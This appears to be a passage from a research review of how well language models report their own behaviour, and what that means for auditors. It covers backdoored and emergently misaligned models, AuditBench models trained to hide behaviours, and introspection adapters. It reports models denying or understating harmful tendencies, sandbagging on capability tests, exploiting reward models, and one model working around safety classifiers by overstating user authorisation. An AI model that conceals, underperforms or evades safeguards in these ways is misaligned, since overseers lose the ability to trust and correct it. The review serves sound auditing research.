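| Risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |

The models that chose the aligned description also failed to recognise their own harmful answers. When the model trained on insecure code had to pick its own answer from two, it was right 97% of the time for mostly harmless answers, but only 14% of the time for harmful ones. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the model usually rejected its own harmful answers. Asking for ratings revealed some misalignment, as the three models that always chose the aligned description had misalignment scores between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for the original.

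Weckauff and colleagues explain the accurate cases without assuming that the model has access to its own internal states. Fine-tuning on bad advice may lead the model to write as a malicious character would, and such a character would also call itself malicious. This doesn't explain why the models trained on legal and security advice behaved just as badly but described themselves as aligned. A preliminary analysis of the models' activations found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment corresponded to nearly perpendicular directions in every version. Training may therefore be able to change one without the other, and an accurate self-description may depend on whether the training data happens to change both.

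A model may also fail to give any consistent description. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, asked emergently misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave widely varying answers, many of which didn't name the right model or developer. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code seemed normal when asked in plain English, but showed the same confusion when told to answer in the form of a Python string.

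### Matching the question to the behaviour

These results give an auditor some guidance on how to word a question. The table compares wordings for four planted behaviours.

| Behaviour | Wording that worked | Wording that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | Do you prefer risk or safety? | What triggers the behaviour? |
| Writing insecure code | Is your code secure? | Are you an aligned or a misaligned AI? |
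| Avoiding five ingredients | What would you use in this dish? | What would you avoid? |
| Weighing attributes for a character | How heavily do you weigh each one? | The same question, put to a small or briefly trained model |

The row on insecure code combines two studies that used different versions of Qwen 2.5, so the difference between versions may explain some of the contrast. Still, a model can plausibly describe what it was trained to do more easily than the wider effects of that training. Questions about particular tasks are therefore a better starting point than questions about the model's character.

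The successful questions about risk and code also name the possible answers, so an auditor must already suspect the behaviour to ask them. With such questions, a small influence can easily change the answer. An auditor can check whether an answer reflects the fine-tuning by asking the original model the same question, as Plunkett and colleagues did. Asking the fine-tuned model about other people or systems would then show whether the answer is about the model itself or is just a word it now uses more often.

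When a behaviour depends on a trigger or consists of leaving something out, the auditor will probably learn more by giving the model many tasks and looking for a pattern than by asking it directly. The auditor will still miss any trigger that none of the tasks contains.

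## Self-descriptions checked against measured behaviour

When researchers deliberately train a model to behave in a certain way, they know what an accurate self-description would contain. Auditors usually care about tendencies that nobody trained in deliberately, such as how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. Checking a model's description of such a tendency requires measuring its behaviour. Even if the description matches the measurements, the model could be describing a typical AI assistant, because assistants behave alike in many ways.

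### Competing with an outsider

A test for privileged access therefore has to compare a model's predictions about itself with those of another model that has the same evidence. In *Looking Inward*, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own responses, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of examples of how the fine-tuned Llama responded. Both models then had to predict Llama's responses to kinds of prompt that neither had trained on. Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate, although GPT-4o is the stronger model and should have done at least as well if only the examples mattered.

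Each model had to suppose it had received a certain prompt, then state a property of its response, such as the second character or whether a number it gave was even. Asking for the response itself would have been too easy, because the model could just answer the prompt. The models also had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Before training, they were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting properties of its own responses from 32.6% to 49.4%.

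The researchers suggest that the model may simulate itself, working out its response internally and then identifying the property in question. GPT-4o can't do this for Llama because it doesn't have Llama's weights. But a simulation covers only one response at a time, and the trained models failed when the response was long, such as a story. Their new skill also did not carry over to other tests of self-knowledge.

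A model might also predict its own behaviour better than another model does just because the two models differ. GPT-4o and Llama differ in design and training data, so GPT-4o may learn less from examples of Llama's behaviour than a model more similar to Llama would. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this by comparing 21 open models, including copies of OLMo-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. The study did not fine-tune any of the models.

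They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model's own preference between sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂ is

log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂),

which anyone with access to its output probabilities can calculate. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. With privileged access, a model's answers should match its own preferences better than those of a near-identical model. They did not. The correlation between answers and preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Answers did match the preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but after accounting for similarity, Song and colleagues found no extra advantage for a model paired with itself. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result.

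These findings don't contradict *Looking Inward*, because its models also showed little self-knowledge before training. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether training would improve models' self-knowledge of behaviours that arise naturally. They had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour in models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function that picks random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

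The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such an edit would change a response. They trained each model once on examples about itself and once on examples about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign that either had privileged access to its own behaviour. Both models are small, but the result suggests that another model can learn just as much about a model's natural behaviours from the same examples.

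### Nine behaviours and twelve models

Blandfort and Pawar make the broadest comparison of self-report with measured behaviour. Their nine evaluations cover demographic bias, accuracy, sycophancy, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, misuse of tools under pressure, lying under pressure, breaking company policy, handing customers over to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three stronger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), counting each stronger model twice, with and without written reasoning, for a total of twelve.

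In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the model answers 20 questions from each subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and after each answer the user insists that another option is right. If the model gets 16 chemistry questions right at first and then abandons four of those answers, its sycophancy rate for chemistry is 25%. A prediction method estimates this rate for every subject, and its score is the correlation between the estimated and measured rates. The score is therefore high if the estimates are higher for subjects in which the model gives in more often.

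The simplest method is to describe the situation to the model and ask in how many cases out of 100 it would change its answer. Llama-3.3-70B answered 0 for every subject. Identical answers can't rank the subjects, so the method scores zero. When the model was shown each question with the user's objection and asked to predict its own reaction, its predictions had a correlation of +0.20 with its measured behaviour. Averaging the other models' measured rates, without asking Llama anything, gave +0.37.

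Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates are noisy. With only 16 answers, a true rate of 25% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If the true rates varied between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points, the highest correlation one could expect would be

√(15² / (15² + 11²)) ≈ 0.81.

Blandfort and Pawar estimated this noise ceiling for each model and evaluation and left out cases where noise made up more than half of the variation.

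They compared fifteen prediction methods in all. The table gives average correlations for eight of them.

| Information available | Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
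| The model's measured rates in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| Exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test items | Other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Their average, with no question asked | +0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error, so asking about AI agents in general predicted behaviour about as well as asking about the model. The +0.35 for other models is partly due to averaging, which cancels out the errors of individual models. In a fairer comparison, using one model's answers at a time, the answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of other models.

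Self-knowledge could add little in some evaluations. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy across subjects was specific to a model, since models mostly find the same subjects hard. For breaking company policy, the figure was about 97%, so self-knowledge should help most there. But models that saw the test items predicted their own violations with a correlation of only +0.11. This result is less certain than the others because it rests on seven situations, each a long exchange that is hard to predict from its opening.

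The study's best evidence for self-knowledge is that models' answers about specific items helped slightly to predict their own behaviour, even after accounting for the other models' behaviour (partial correlation +0.12). But a model can gain this advantage by reading an item well, without knowing anything about itself.

Asking a model in which of two situations it was more likely to do something gave +0.22 from descriptions alone, perhaps because the model never had to state an incriminating rate. Testing the model on new scenarios that another AI wrote from the same descriptions gave only +0.14 on average, but +0.56 for blackmail and similar acts, the highest of any method.

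### The flattering bias

Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general did change the rates they gave. In the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, they rated themselves on average 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they could see the exact items. For accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher when they had only a description. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, but they had predicted in advance that self-reports would understate the measured rates. For misuse of tools under pressure, self-reports were 42 points below the measured rate.

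Making the question more explicit could worsen the bias. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would choose the option worth more points 75% of the time on average. When the description spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, its prediction dropped to zero.

Models may show this bias without trying to look good. When asked what they would do, they tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", and give a rate of exactly zero, but they estimated a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. The experiments couldn't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. In either case, an auditor should not be reassured by "I would not", and would do better to ask how often AI assistants in general show the behaviour.

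### Stronger models

On the four evaluations suitable for comparing models of different strength, the self-reports of the three stronger models scored only 0.02 higher than those of the smaller ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so self-knowledge may improve modestly as models get stronger. But the stronger models' predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Written reasoning helped two of the three stronger models make better predictions from the exact items, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general.

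Blandfort and Pawar think that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that ordinary training never rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. If so, a stronger model would understand assistants in general better without knowing more about itself. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, but this explanation gives no reason to expect that greater ability alone would solve the problem.

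### What would count as introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that self-reports must meet two conditions to count as introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain. The second is that the model represents something about its own states, and isn't merely affected by them. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could be very accurate, but would contain no representation of the state it reacts to. By this standard, the self-simulation that may explain the results in *Looking Inward* meets the first condition but not the second.

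Singh and colleagues then re-examined some well-known positive results. Ji-An and colleagues had trained a classifier on a model's activations as it processed sentences about ethical and unethical acts, and used the classifier to sort the activations into two groups. After seeing examples labelled by group, the model could label new sentences. It appeared to do this by monitoring its own activations, but the groups largely matched whether the acts were ethical, which could be inferred from the text. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier, so that the groups still came from the activations but no longer matched the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

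In another version, the groups were based on the direction in which the activations varied most. A simple classifier that saw only the text's initial word vectors, before the model had processed them, did at least as well as the model. These controls remove the evidence for privileged access but don't rule it out, since a model might have some access to its activations and still be unable to report on an arbitrary direction in them.

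The second re-examination was of an experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, in which Claude models sometimes noticed when a steering vector for some concept had been added to their activations. Such a change isn't in the prompt, so the test meets the first condition. But a model could pass by detecting only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials that left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had passed the original test, but they often reported these trials as tampering with their activations. They also failed to tell the two kinds of trial apart when the question offered both as options. The researchers had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested, which might have done better.

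Smaller models may be unable to report such changes when asked, even when their activations contain information about them. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open models with up to 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guessing. But in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the change, a simple classifier detected it from the activations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but reported less confidence in it after a real change.

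### Evidence from inside the model

Singh and colleagues want evidence about how a model produces its reports, and Atkinson and colleagues provide some for planted preferences. Atkinson's group requires a self-report to be both accurate and grounded, meaning that the behaviour and the report have a common cause inside the model. They compared the adapter weights behind their models' choices and reports, and also tested the link causally. For either choosing or reporting, they found the weight matrices that mattered most, switched off the rest of the adapter and measured how well the other task still worked. Models with accurate self-reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than models with inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

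This still doesn't meet the second condition, because a model could use one stored preference for both tasks. But an auditor may not need that condition. If the behaviour and the report have a common cause, the report should change when the behaviour does, which makes it useful to the auditor.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, also found a causal link, this time for states that nobody had trained into the models. They had eight open models hold ten-turn conversations and rate their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness from 0 to 9. For each state, they found a direction in the activations that tracked it. Pushing the activations along that direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings depend on internal information.

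However, the ratings were only weakly related to the model's activations during its previous response, and more strongly related to those just after the question. The question shifted the measured state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last response shifted it just as much. The ratings weren't specific either. A rating was most closely related to the direction for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and it also resembled the rating the model gave for the user. Martorell and Bianchi note that the activations just after the question may partly encode the coming answer, which would exaggerate their link with the rating and make the ratings even less informative about the model's earlier state.

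### Why planted behaviours are easier to report

Models can often describe planted behaviours, such as a preference for risky gambles, but they do poorly at describing their natural tendencies. This is partly because the tests differ. Studies of planted behaviours mostly test whether a model can tell that it has a tendency, while Blandfort and Pawar's correlations measure whether it can tell where the tendency is stronger. A model that correctly said it sometimes gives in to users would get no credit for that in the correlations. The tests can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models also understated their rates by 19 percentage points on average when they had only a description.

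Blandfort and Pawar suggest a deeper reason. A model can compute the second character of its response while it processes the question, so training can teach it to report that character. But how often it gives in on chemistry questions is a pattern across many separate conversations and isn't represented in any one of them. Planted preferences are probably an intermediate case. They affect behaviour in many situations, but fine-tuning can store them as a single direction or a compact set of weights that is also active when someone asks about them.

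Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on how often each had answered yes to various kinds of question. The models became better at predicting these rates, but fine-tuning also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly reflected how they had behaved before the training. The improvement did not transfer broadly to other behaviours. Practice at predicting single responses did not help the models predict overall rates either.

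Karvonen and colleagues found a similar contrast in tools that translate a model's activations into words or labelled features. These tools have helped auditors find planted behaviours, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in the activations that nothing in the prompt explains. For natural behaviours, none of the three tools they tried helped Claude Opus 4.8 predict which edits to a prompt would change the response. The cause of these behaviours was usually an ordinary feature of the prompt, such as the parameter names that misled Gemma. The tools' output generally included both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that the feature caused the behaviour.

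## Questioning models whose secrets are known

When a deployed model denies having a harmful tendency, an auditor can rarely check the denial. Researchers therefore practice audits on models in which they have planted a secret, and count how often each method of questioning reveals it.

Some of the first practice audits were games played by people. In one, three of four teams found the hidden objective of a model that Anthropic researchers had trained. But such games need skilled auditors, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) follows later work that used an AI agent as the auditor, which can start afresh any number of times.

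After planting a secret in a rehearsal model, researchers usually train the model to withhold it, which they did not do with the models that learned to take risks or avoid ingredients. They do this because a model that admits everything is trivially easy to audit, and a dangerous one might not be. But the recipe model seems to have been unable to list the ingredients it avoided, while a model trained to withhold its secret may deny it despite being able to state it. A method that overcomes this training may therefore be useless with a model that never learned to put its behaviour into words.

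### Facts a model uses and denies

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* studied three families of such models, including the ones that played Taboo. Models in the second family learned to give advice suited to a user of one gender and to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. The training examples never stated the gender, so these models had to infer it from the advice, as GPT-3.5 inferred Paris from distances. Models in the third family followed an encoded instruction in their prompt but would not reveal it.

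The researchers first checked that the models could use their secrets. The trained models did about as well as ordinary models given the secret in their prompt, both on questions whose answers depended on the user's gender and on similar tests for the other families. So the trained models clearly held the information, and ignorance can't explain their denials.

A smaller model then played the auditor and had to guess the secret from the results of one investigation technique. Many of the techniques led to better guesses than simple baselines did. The most effective ones used only the inputs and outputs of the model with the secret. Techniques that read that model's internal activations also helped consistently, but not as much.

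The auditor had an easier task than a real one would, because it already knew that there was a secret and what kind of secret it was. When the secret was a gender, it had only two options to choose from. A real auditor would first have to find out whether the model was hiding anything.

### Learning from descriptions or demonstrations

AuditBench is a larger and harder collection of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, all playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing sources about AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model to withhold it.

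Half of the models learned from demonstrations, training on 3,000 conversations chosen to bring out the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from descriptions, training on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. After training, every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

For the secrecy training, one AI system tried to get PRISM-4 to admit its behaviour, and another rewrote the answers that revealed it. Some models trained only on the rewritten answers, as examples to follow. Others also trained on the original admissions, as examples to avoid, which made them more secretive.

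Sheshadri and colleagues counted how often a model mentioned its hidden behaviour when answering unrelated prompts. Models trained on descriptions admitted their behaviour more often than models trained on demonstrations, both before and after the secrecy training. Before that training, all of the models trained on descriptions admitted their behaviour frequently, while most of those trained on demonstrations did not do so reliably.

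The difference makes sense if admitting a behavior depends partly on recall. The documents state what PRISM-4 does, and the prompt identifies the model as PRISM-4, so a model trained on them only has to recall something it has read, as in the experiment with descriptions of the chatbot Pangolin. A model trained on demonstrations has to describe a tendency that its training examples showed but may never have stated.

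Sheshadri and colleagues take the early admissions as a sign that the models are aware of their hidden behaviours. This is plausible for the demonstration models that made these admissions, but an admission from a description model may show only that it remembers a fact about PRISM-4.

The early results also suggest that these models aren't merely refusing to talk. If a demonstration model rarely admitted its behaviour even before the secrecy training, that training can't be the only reason for its later silence. A finished model may therefore be unwilling to report its behaviour, unable to, or both, and a failed interview doesn't show which. The versions from before the secrecy training are more informative for studying what models are unable to report.

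### What an investigating agent found

The auditor in AuditBench is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is investigating, and in most conditions it has one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

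| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw-text continuations, requested one at a time | About 35% |
| Many raw-text continuations at once | 58.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

Chat worked well for identifying behaviours that appear in ordinary replies. For example, the agent reliably identified flattery and self-promotion by observing them, even though the models rarely admitted to them.

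The best tool had the model continue many pieces of text outside the chat format. With it, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 86.6% of runs on description models with weaker secrecy training and 82.6% of runs on those with stronger secrecy training. The overall rate was 58.0%, and the four groups of models are equal in size, so the average for the demonstration models was about 31%, which is no better than the agent did with chat alone over the whole benchmark.

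The headline gain therefore comes almost entirely from models trained on documents describing their own behaviour. When such a model continues a raw text, it may reproduce the kind of document it trained on. This resembles Calderon and colleagues' test for an encoded fact. The method works when the training data describes the behaviour, which an auditor can't count on.

No tool helped much with the hardest group of models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger secrecy training. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and the best tool beat ordinary chat by 2.1 percentage points.

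The honesty vector failed even though it made the models more forthcoming. Researchers computed it from the difference between a model's activations for honest and dishonest replies. When it was added, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time following these false leads. More admissions help an auditor only if the true ones increase more than the false ones.

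The agent also failed to make use of tools and evidence it had. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text continuation tool, it never used it. One behaviour was to become much more peppy as a conversation went on. The summaries of test conversations described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent took it for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that coming up with the right hypothesis is hard, even though it is easy to check whether evidence fits a given one. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might narrow this gap.

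Sometimes indirect evidence was enough to suggest a hypothesis. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. It did not state this condition when asked, and the agent rarely discovered it through chat alone. But the model had learned who its users were likely to be, so when a tool made it write users' messages as well as the assistant's, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on a demonstration model.

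AuditBench's success rates don't show how often an audit raises a false alarm, because every model in the benchmark has some hidden behaviour and the scoring doesn't penalise wrong guesses. The models were all made by narrowly fine-tuning a single original model, and behaviours trained in this way may leave clearer traces than tendencies that emerge gradually during a developer's main training.

### Training a model to report

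Researchers can train a model to answer the questions they already have instead of looking for better ones. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) introduced a method in which researchers give models known behaviours, then train a further adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. The adapter did not generalise to behaviours unlike those it was trained on.

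In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) expanded the method by assembling 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories. One kind of model answered mathematics questions correctly only when given a password, another always chose the cheapest home, and another played down fire risks. Each model came with a correct description of its planted behaviour.

They then trained a single introspection adapter, *A*, on many of these models together. Write *M* for the original model and Δᵢ for the adapter that planted behaviour *i*, which stays frozen. Let *x* be a general question, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and *y* a correct description of behaviour *i*. Training minimises the loss

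*L*(*A*) = −average of log *P*(*y* | *x*; *M* + Δᵢ + *A*),

where the average runs over all the models and questions, and the plus signs mean adding adapters to the original weights.

The questions are general and contain no clue to the behaviour. *A* is the same for every model, and only Δᵢ differs. If the answers did not depend on Δᵢ, they could at best be guesses about which of several hundred behaviours the current model had. To lower the loss further, *A* has to make the answer depend on what Δᵢ changed.

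A second training stage was meant to reduce invented reports. The researchers had the adapter produce several reports on models it had not yet been trained on, and another language model scored each report from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports that scored at least two points lower. They also paired correct descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. They then trained the adapter to make the better report in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

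Whether the outcome is a self-report depends partly on how one groups the terms. Adding adapters in a different order gives the same weights, so

(*M* + Δᵢ) + *A* = (*M* + *A*) + Δᵢ.

The combined model can be read as a fine-tuned model that has gained the ability to describe itself, or as a trained interpreter, *M* + *A* (the original model plus an adapter), into which someone has loaded the change to be described. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* accepts both readings. Shenoy and colleagues likewise don't claim that their method produces introspection in the strict sense of *Looking Inward*. The second reading is more practical for an auditor because it treats the adapter as an instrument that needs testing like any other.

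### How far the trained reports reach

Shenoy and colleagues tested simpler adapters that lacked the second stage on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion weights. Without an adapter, the larger models were no better than the smaller ones at describing their planted behaviours, and every model was correct less than 10% of the time. Training an adapter helped the larger models more, raising the rate to 37.7% for the smallest model and 77.3% for the largest.

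These rates are for new behaviours from the same categories as the training examples. Rates were much lower for behaviours from unfamiliar categories. In another experiment with the 14-billion-weight model, increasing the number of training categories from one to seven raised the rate on familiar kinds of behaviour from 20.5% to 64.4%. The rate on AuditBench rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, and adding more categories did not improve it further.

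An adapter for Llama 3.3 70B, trained with both stages, did better. The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs with it as the extra tool. Shenoy and colleagues describe this as better than every earlier tool, since the next best in their comparison scored 53%. But the later version of AuditBench reports 58.0% for raw-text continuations. Even if all 896 runs with each tool were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points, so a one-point lead is no evidence that the adapter is better.

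The adapter could still be more useful where the raw-text method fails. It gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. Because 28 of the 56 learned from demonstrations and 28 did not, the 50 must include at least 22 that learned from demonstrations. However, one correct description among many wrong ones helps an auditor only if the auditor can tell which one is correct.

The adapter also worked on some models made for other studies. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that complied with harmful requests if the requests were encrypted. The models' training data would look harmless or meaningless to a reader. In five attempts per model, each with five guesses, the adapter identified the harmful compliance at least once for seven of the nine. It never mentioned the cipher. The researchers explain that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, so the models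 had not learned it as part of their own behaviour. This fits earlier findings that models describe a behaviour more easily than its trigger.

A harder test used a model that had learned 52 ways to exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores another model's answers during training. The model had also been trained not to disclose this. In answer to 100 general questions, it disclosed two of the 52 behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it. One of the 16 was a behaviour it had picked up by generalising from the others. It never stated the goal that connected them, which was to get high scores.

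An auditor who cares more about the goal than the individual habits will have to infer it, and those 16 admissions might be enough. The adapter had trained on descriptions of single behaviours and had not been taught to look for a common purpose.

The method's main weakness is that the adapter tends to report behaviours it was trained on even in models that lack them. Its reports also depend on the mix of models in its training data. When the researchers included models with harmless roles, such as a careful medical expert, the average rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suggest that training on so many harmless models made the adapter less likely to report harm.

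Adapters are also less effective on behaviours the model already had before the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models that never admitted their behaviours and used each as the original model *M* for a new adapter. With these adapters, the models reported the hidden behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training. An auditor who has only a developer's finished model, and no earlier version, would have to train the adapter on a model that already has the behaviour.

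Very small adapters can also work. In the 14-billion-weight model, adding a single fixed vector at one layer raised the reporting rate to 2.38 times its unaided level. A vector that is the same for every model can't contain hundreds of different descriptions, so their content must come from the fine-tuned weights. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out information the model already has in accessible form. This is persuasive, but it doesn't establish self-knowledge, because the vector might just make the model more likely to talk about whatever concepts fine-tuning has made more active.

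### Changes that nobody planted

All of these reports concern planted behaviours, but fine-tuning can also have side effects. For example, training a model on customer-support conversations might make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to report such changes.

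They collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published for a variety of purposes. No descriptions of side effects existed for these models, so the researchers had to measure them. They gave each model 1,523 prompts in 13 categories, such as violence and cybercrime, and scored every reply from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with a harmful request. For each category, the shift is

shift = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original.

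For example, if a model's average for cybercrime rose from 1.8 to 2.3, a shift of +0.5, the correct report would be that the model had become riskier in that category.

The adapters learned to report shifts in models they had not seen, and in categories left out of their training. This is a significant advance on tests with planted behaviours, because nobody wrote the correct answers into the fine-tuning data. But the questions named the category, so the auditor was using the adapter to check an existing suspicion. Someone also had to test the 213 models in the ordinary way before an adapter could learn from them.

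Yoshida and colleagues also redesigned the adapter. The standard version adds its output to a layer's output without receiving the fine-tuning's contribution to that layer as a separate input. The new version takes the original layer's output and the fine-tuning's contribution as two inputs, and its output replaces that contribution. On average, it gave better reports than the standard design.

With this design it is harder to say that the fine-tuned model is describing itself, because the process is more like having the original model read a record of what changed. At each adapted layer, the original weights work as before, and the fine-tuning reaches the rest of the network only after the adapter has processed it. When the researchers tested which internal parts determined the verdict of "safer" or "riskier", the original weights in the late layers had the most influence.

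### What a denial is worth

The value of a denial depends on two rates. One is how often a model with the behaviour admits it, and the other is how often a model without it makes a false admission. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain behaviour. If it does, it will admit this 10% of the time when asked, and if it doesn't, it will falsely admit it 2% of the time. After a denial, the probability that the model has the behaviour is

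(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 9.3%.

The denial has barely changed the auditor's estimate, because models with the behaviour deny it 90% of the time and models without it deny it 98% of the time. An admission would be much more informative. It is five times as likely from a model with the behaviour as from one without it, so it would raise the probability that this model has the behaviour to about 36%.

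The table repeats the calculation for other rates, always starting from 10%. The first three rows use illustrative rates, although 77% is close to what the adapter achieved with the largest Qwen3 model.

| Admits it if true | Admits it if false | Probability after a denial | Probability after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 9.3% | 36% |
| 77% | 2% | 2.5% | 81% |
| 77% | 50% | 4.9% | 15% |
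| 33.0% | 15.8% | 8.1% | 19% |

The last row uses measured rates. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that had been trained to underperform deliberately on capability tests, and that ten earlier methods had failed to detect reliably. With the adapter, these models reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which had other faults but not this one. The adapter's reports are therefore some evidence of deliberate underperformance, but after a single report the probability that a model is doing it is still only about one in five.

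Asking again helps only if the answers are independent. With the rates from the first row, 20 independent denials would lower the probability that the model has the behaviour to about 2%. But if the 10% means that one in ten models with the behaviour always admits it and the other nine never do, later answers add almost nothing to the first. Training a model to withhold something tends to produce this kind of consistency, because it affects all of the model's answers to such questions. Varying the method of questioning is therefore more useful than repeating the question.

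A denial can be evidence of the behaviour. In Agarwal's recipe experiment, the original model named at least one of the five ingredients in 65% of its answers when told that it had been trained to avoid some, while the model that had been trained to avoid them did so in 19%. An auditor who thought there was a 10% chance that a model had this ban, and then got an answer that named none of the five, should raise the estimate to about 20%. To tell whether a denial is evidence for or against a behaviour, auditors have to put the same question to models that lack it. AuditBench allows this comparison because, for each behaviour, 52 of its 56 models were not trained to have it.

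### How Anthropic uses interviews

Anthropic interviews its models before release and publishes the results in reports called system cards. The model welfare chapter of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, covers automated interviews about how the model regards its own circumstances. The model's view was mildly positive.

The summary of the alignment findings relies instead on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, tests by outside partners, and monitoring of the model's use within the company. The monitoring caught cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and some related incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses monitored. An interviewer would be unlikely to learn about behaviour this rare by asking the model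 how it usually acts.

The most frequent concern in the model's interview answers was whether its self-reports were valid, and the answers often included the caveat that it might respond positively only because of its training. Anthropic also found that the model's self-ratings were highly consistent from one interview to the next. This consistency is weak evidence that the ratings are accurate, for the same reason that 20 denials may be little better evidence than one.

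The self-ratings of Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, differed somewhat from its behaviour. Anthropic reports that the model's self-rated sentiment in interviews was among the highest and most consistent of any model it had evaluated. The emotional tone of its behaviour in training, use and audits was neutral to mildly positive, much like that of previous models.

The model's answers also depended on what it had read. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model put the chance that it deserves moral consideration at 41%. Its estimate fell to between 15% and 35% after it could consult a draft of the system card and many internal documents. The documents may have made it better informed, or it may have learned from them what the company thought. Either way, the 41% was not a fixed reading of an internal state.

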